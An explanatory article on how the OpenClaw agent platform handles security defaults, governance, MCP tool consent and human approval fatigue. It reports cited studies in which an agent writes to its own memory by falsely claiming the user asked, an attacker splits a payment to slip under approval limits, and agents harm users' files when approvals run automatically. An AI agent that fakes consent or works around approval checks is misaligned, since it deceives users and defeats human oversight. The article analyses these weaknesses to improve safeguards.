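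Users who turn off a guardrail should be responsible for the result, and the project should be responsible for what happens to users who keep the default settings. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user adds an agent to a group chat, which is quick, feels like adding a friend, and may break an assumption OpenClaw's security depends on. Fortune (2026) reported that most average users are unlikely to fully understand these security problems. A trust model on a documentation page won't reach them, so the project should warn them at the step where they let other people talk to the agent.

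In the interview with GitHub, OpenClaw's maintainers said that users complained when tighter defaults restricted what the agent could reach, but that leaving access open risked security incidents. Steinberger admits in his post that some of the hardening took features away from ordinary users, mostly to stop threats that arise when several people share a system. The project still made the changes because companies now run OpenClaw on shared systems.

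### From one founder to a foundation

Steinberger used to make OpenClaw's releases alone. Now he and an employee of the OpenClaw Foundation make them together, and each release needs a sign-off. The foundation has a charter and a technical steering committee, and its staff include Avant and Vincent Koc, its chief architect. Steinberger works for OpenAI, where he runs the Claw Labs team. He wrote on X that OpenAI had hired him, "not OpenClaw", and that the foundation had sponsors rather than owners.

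Those sponsors and partners do much of the work. According to OpenClaw's post, OpenAI provided free use of its models and a tool that looks for security flaws. Nvidia contributed engineers, and Tencent added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub. Atlassian and other companies pressed for better records of what agents do and better handling of passwords. Microsoft and GitHub helped through GitHub's fund for securing open-source projects.

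None of this shows that a sponsor chose a default, but this kind of support still affects which problems get attention first. A company with hundreds of agents can send engineers to work on the audit records and separate identities it wants, while someone with one agent on a laptop who wants fewer interruptions can only complain. OpenAI is in the most delicate position, because it employs OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, and sells a competing way to control agents. Steinberger's post recommends connecting OpenAI's Codex to OpenClaw to get Codex's checks on individual actions. That may be good advice, but it is less persuasive because OpenAI pays him.

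Limiting how many steering-committee members may share an employer, as Python does for its council, would help answer such doubts. Publishing who approved a change like the one in March would also help.

### Why MCP cannot enforce consent

OpenClaw also connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's maintainers can call for a person's consent before a model uses a tool, but they can't enforce this because the request for consent has to appear in the host application, which they don't control.

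When a model wants to use a tool, the client (the program that runs the model) sends a request to the server that provides the tool. The request contains the tool's name and details such as the text of a page to publish. The server receives nothing else, so it can't check whether the client showed anyone an approval question or whether that person read it before clicking. Adding "the user agreed" to the request would not help, because the client would be the only source for that claim. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a similar weakness in simulation. An agent could write to its own memory without approval by claiming that a user had asked for it.

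The client's developers decide what consent means in practice. In OpenClaw, a user who chooses "Allow Always" for an MCP tool can create a lasting permission for one agent to use that tool on one server, "with any arguments". Someone who approves the publication of one harmless page may therefore approve every later page, whatever it contains. OpenClaw is much stricter about shell commands, where "always" covers only the same command, with the same details, in the same folder. Another client could ask the user about every use of the same MCP tool, and the server would receive identical messages from both clients.

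A server's owner can add a server-side check. For example, a bank could refuse to move money until the customer confirms the payment in the bank's own app, no matter how carefully the client had asked for approval. This returns the decision to someone who can enforce it, but few makers of calendar tools will make the effort.

### Approving by habit

An approval request protects the user only if the user thinks about it. The clearest measurement of how attention fades comes from a related task, reviewing code that AI agents submit to software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the share they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines.

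Approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar, and the typical submission stayed the same size, which suggests that better agent code doesn't explain the rise. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Habit is a likely explanation, but reviewers may also have learned, correctly, which agents they could trust. The 14.5-point figure from code review shouldn't be applied to requests to run a command, because a request takes a second to answer and a review can take an hour.

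Evidence about commands is rougher. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. Because the reports describe problems, they can't show how often people approve without reading when nothing goes wrong.

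The second group matters because paying more attention would not have helped them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file may contain dangerous code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the designs in use and found that most requests show only a bare command on a single line. Richer displays, such as a before-and-after view, exist mainly for file edits.

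People who approve everything may not trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving". Developers should therefore be careful about treating a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

### Letting rules decide

Alternatively, software can handle routine cases and ask a person only about the rest, as one OpenClaw mode does. Commands on the allowlist run at once, and an automatic reviewer checks most others. The reviewer can allow a command once, refuse it and give the agent a reason, or pass it to a person. Some commands always go to a person, including those that start a new shell in a way that could run hidden startup files.

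A rule applies the same test to the five-hundredth request as to the first. It can also catch patterns that a person reviewing one request at a time would miss. In one scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker split a large payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers added a limit on the total, after which it always failed. Asking a person to approve each small payment would have been tedious and might well have failed, since each payment looked harmless.

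The same researchers simulated people who become more likely to approve with every question. Asking fewer questions helped only when the remaining ones concerned actions that mattered. The researchers assumed how quickly people tire, so the result doesn't measure real behavior. It still gives designers a reason to doubt the simplest remedy, which is to ask less about everything.

Each kind of automatic rule has a weakness. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* points out that "always allow" quietly widens what the agent may do, and that a sandbox protects the user only if it is set up correctly. According to the paper, only screening by risk promised both few questions for the user and good security, but in May 2026 it found no product that used this approach. OpenClaw's documentation described its automatic reviewer a month later. Users most need to know how often that reviewer lets a harmful command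 through and how often it stops a harmless one.

For repeating tasks, OpenClaw now offers a permanent permission that is narrower than a general "always allow". For example, a user can approve a nightly backup once, and the approvals page then shows the exact command, the automation it belongs to and how many times it has run. If the user withdraws the permission, OpenClaw prompts for approval again before the next backup. This is safer than "always allow" because the user can still see what they approved months ago.

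Developers can also test whether reviewers are still paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how quickly reviewers answer and how often they refuse, and planting wrong but harmless proposals that the system stops before they take effect. If reviewers approve most of these, the agent has more freedom than its settings suggest, and its developers should write a rule for those actions instead of asking reviewers to approve them.
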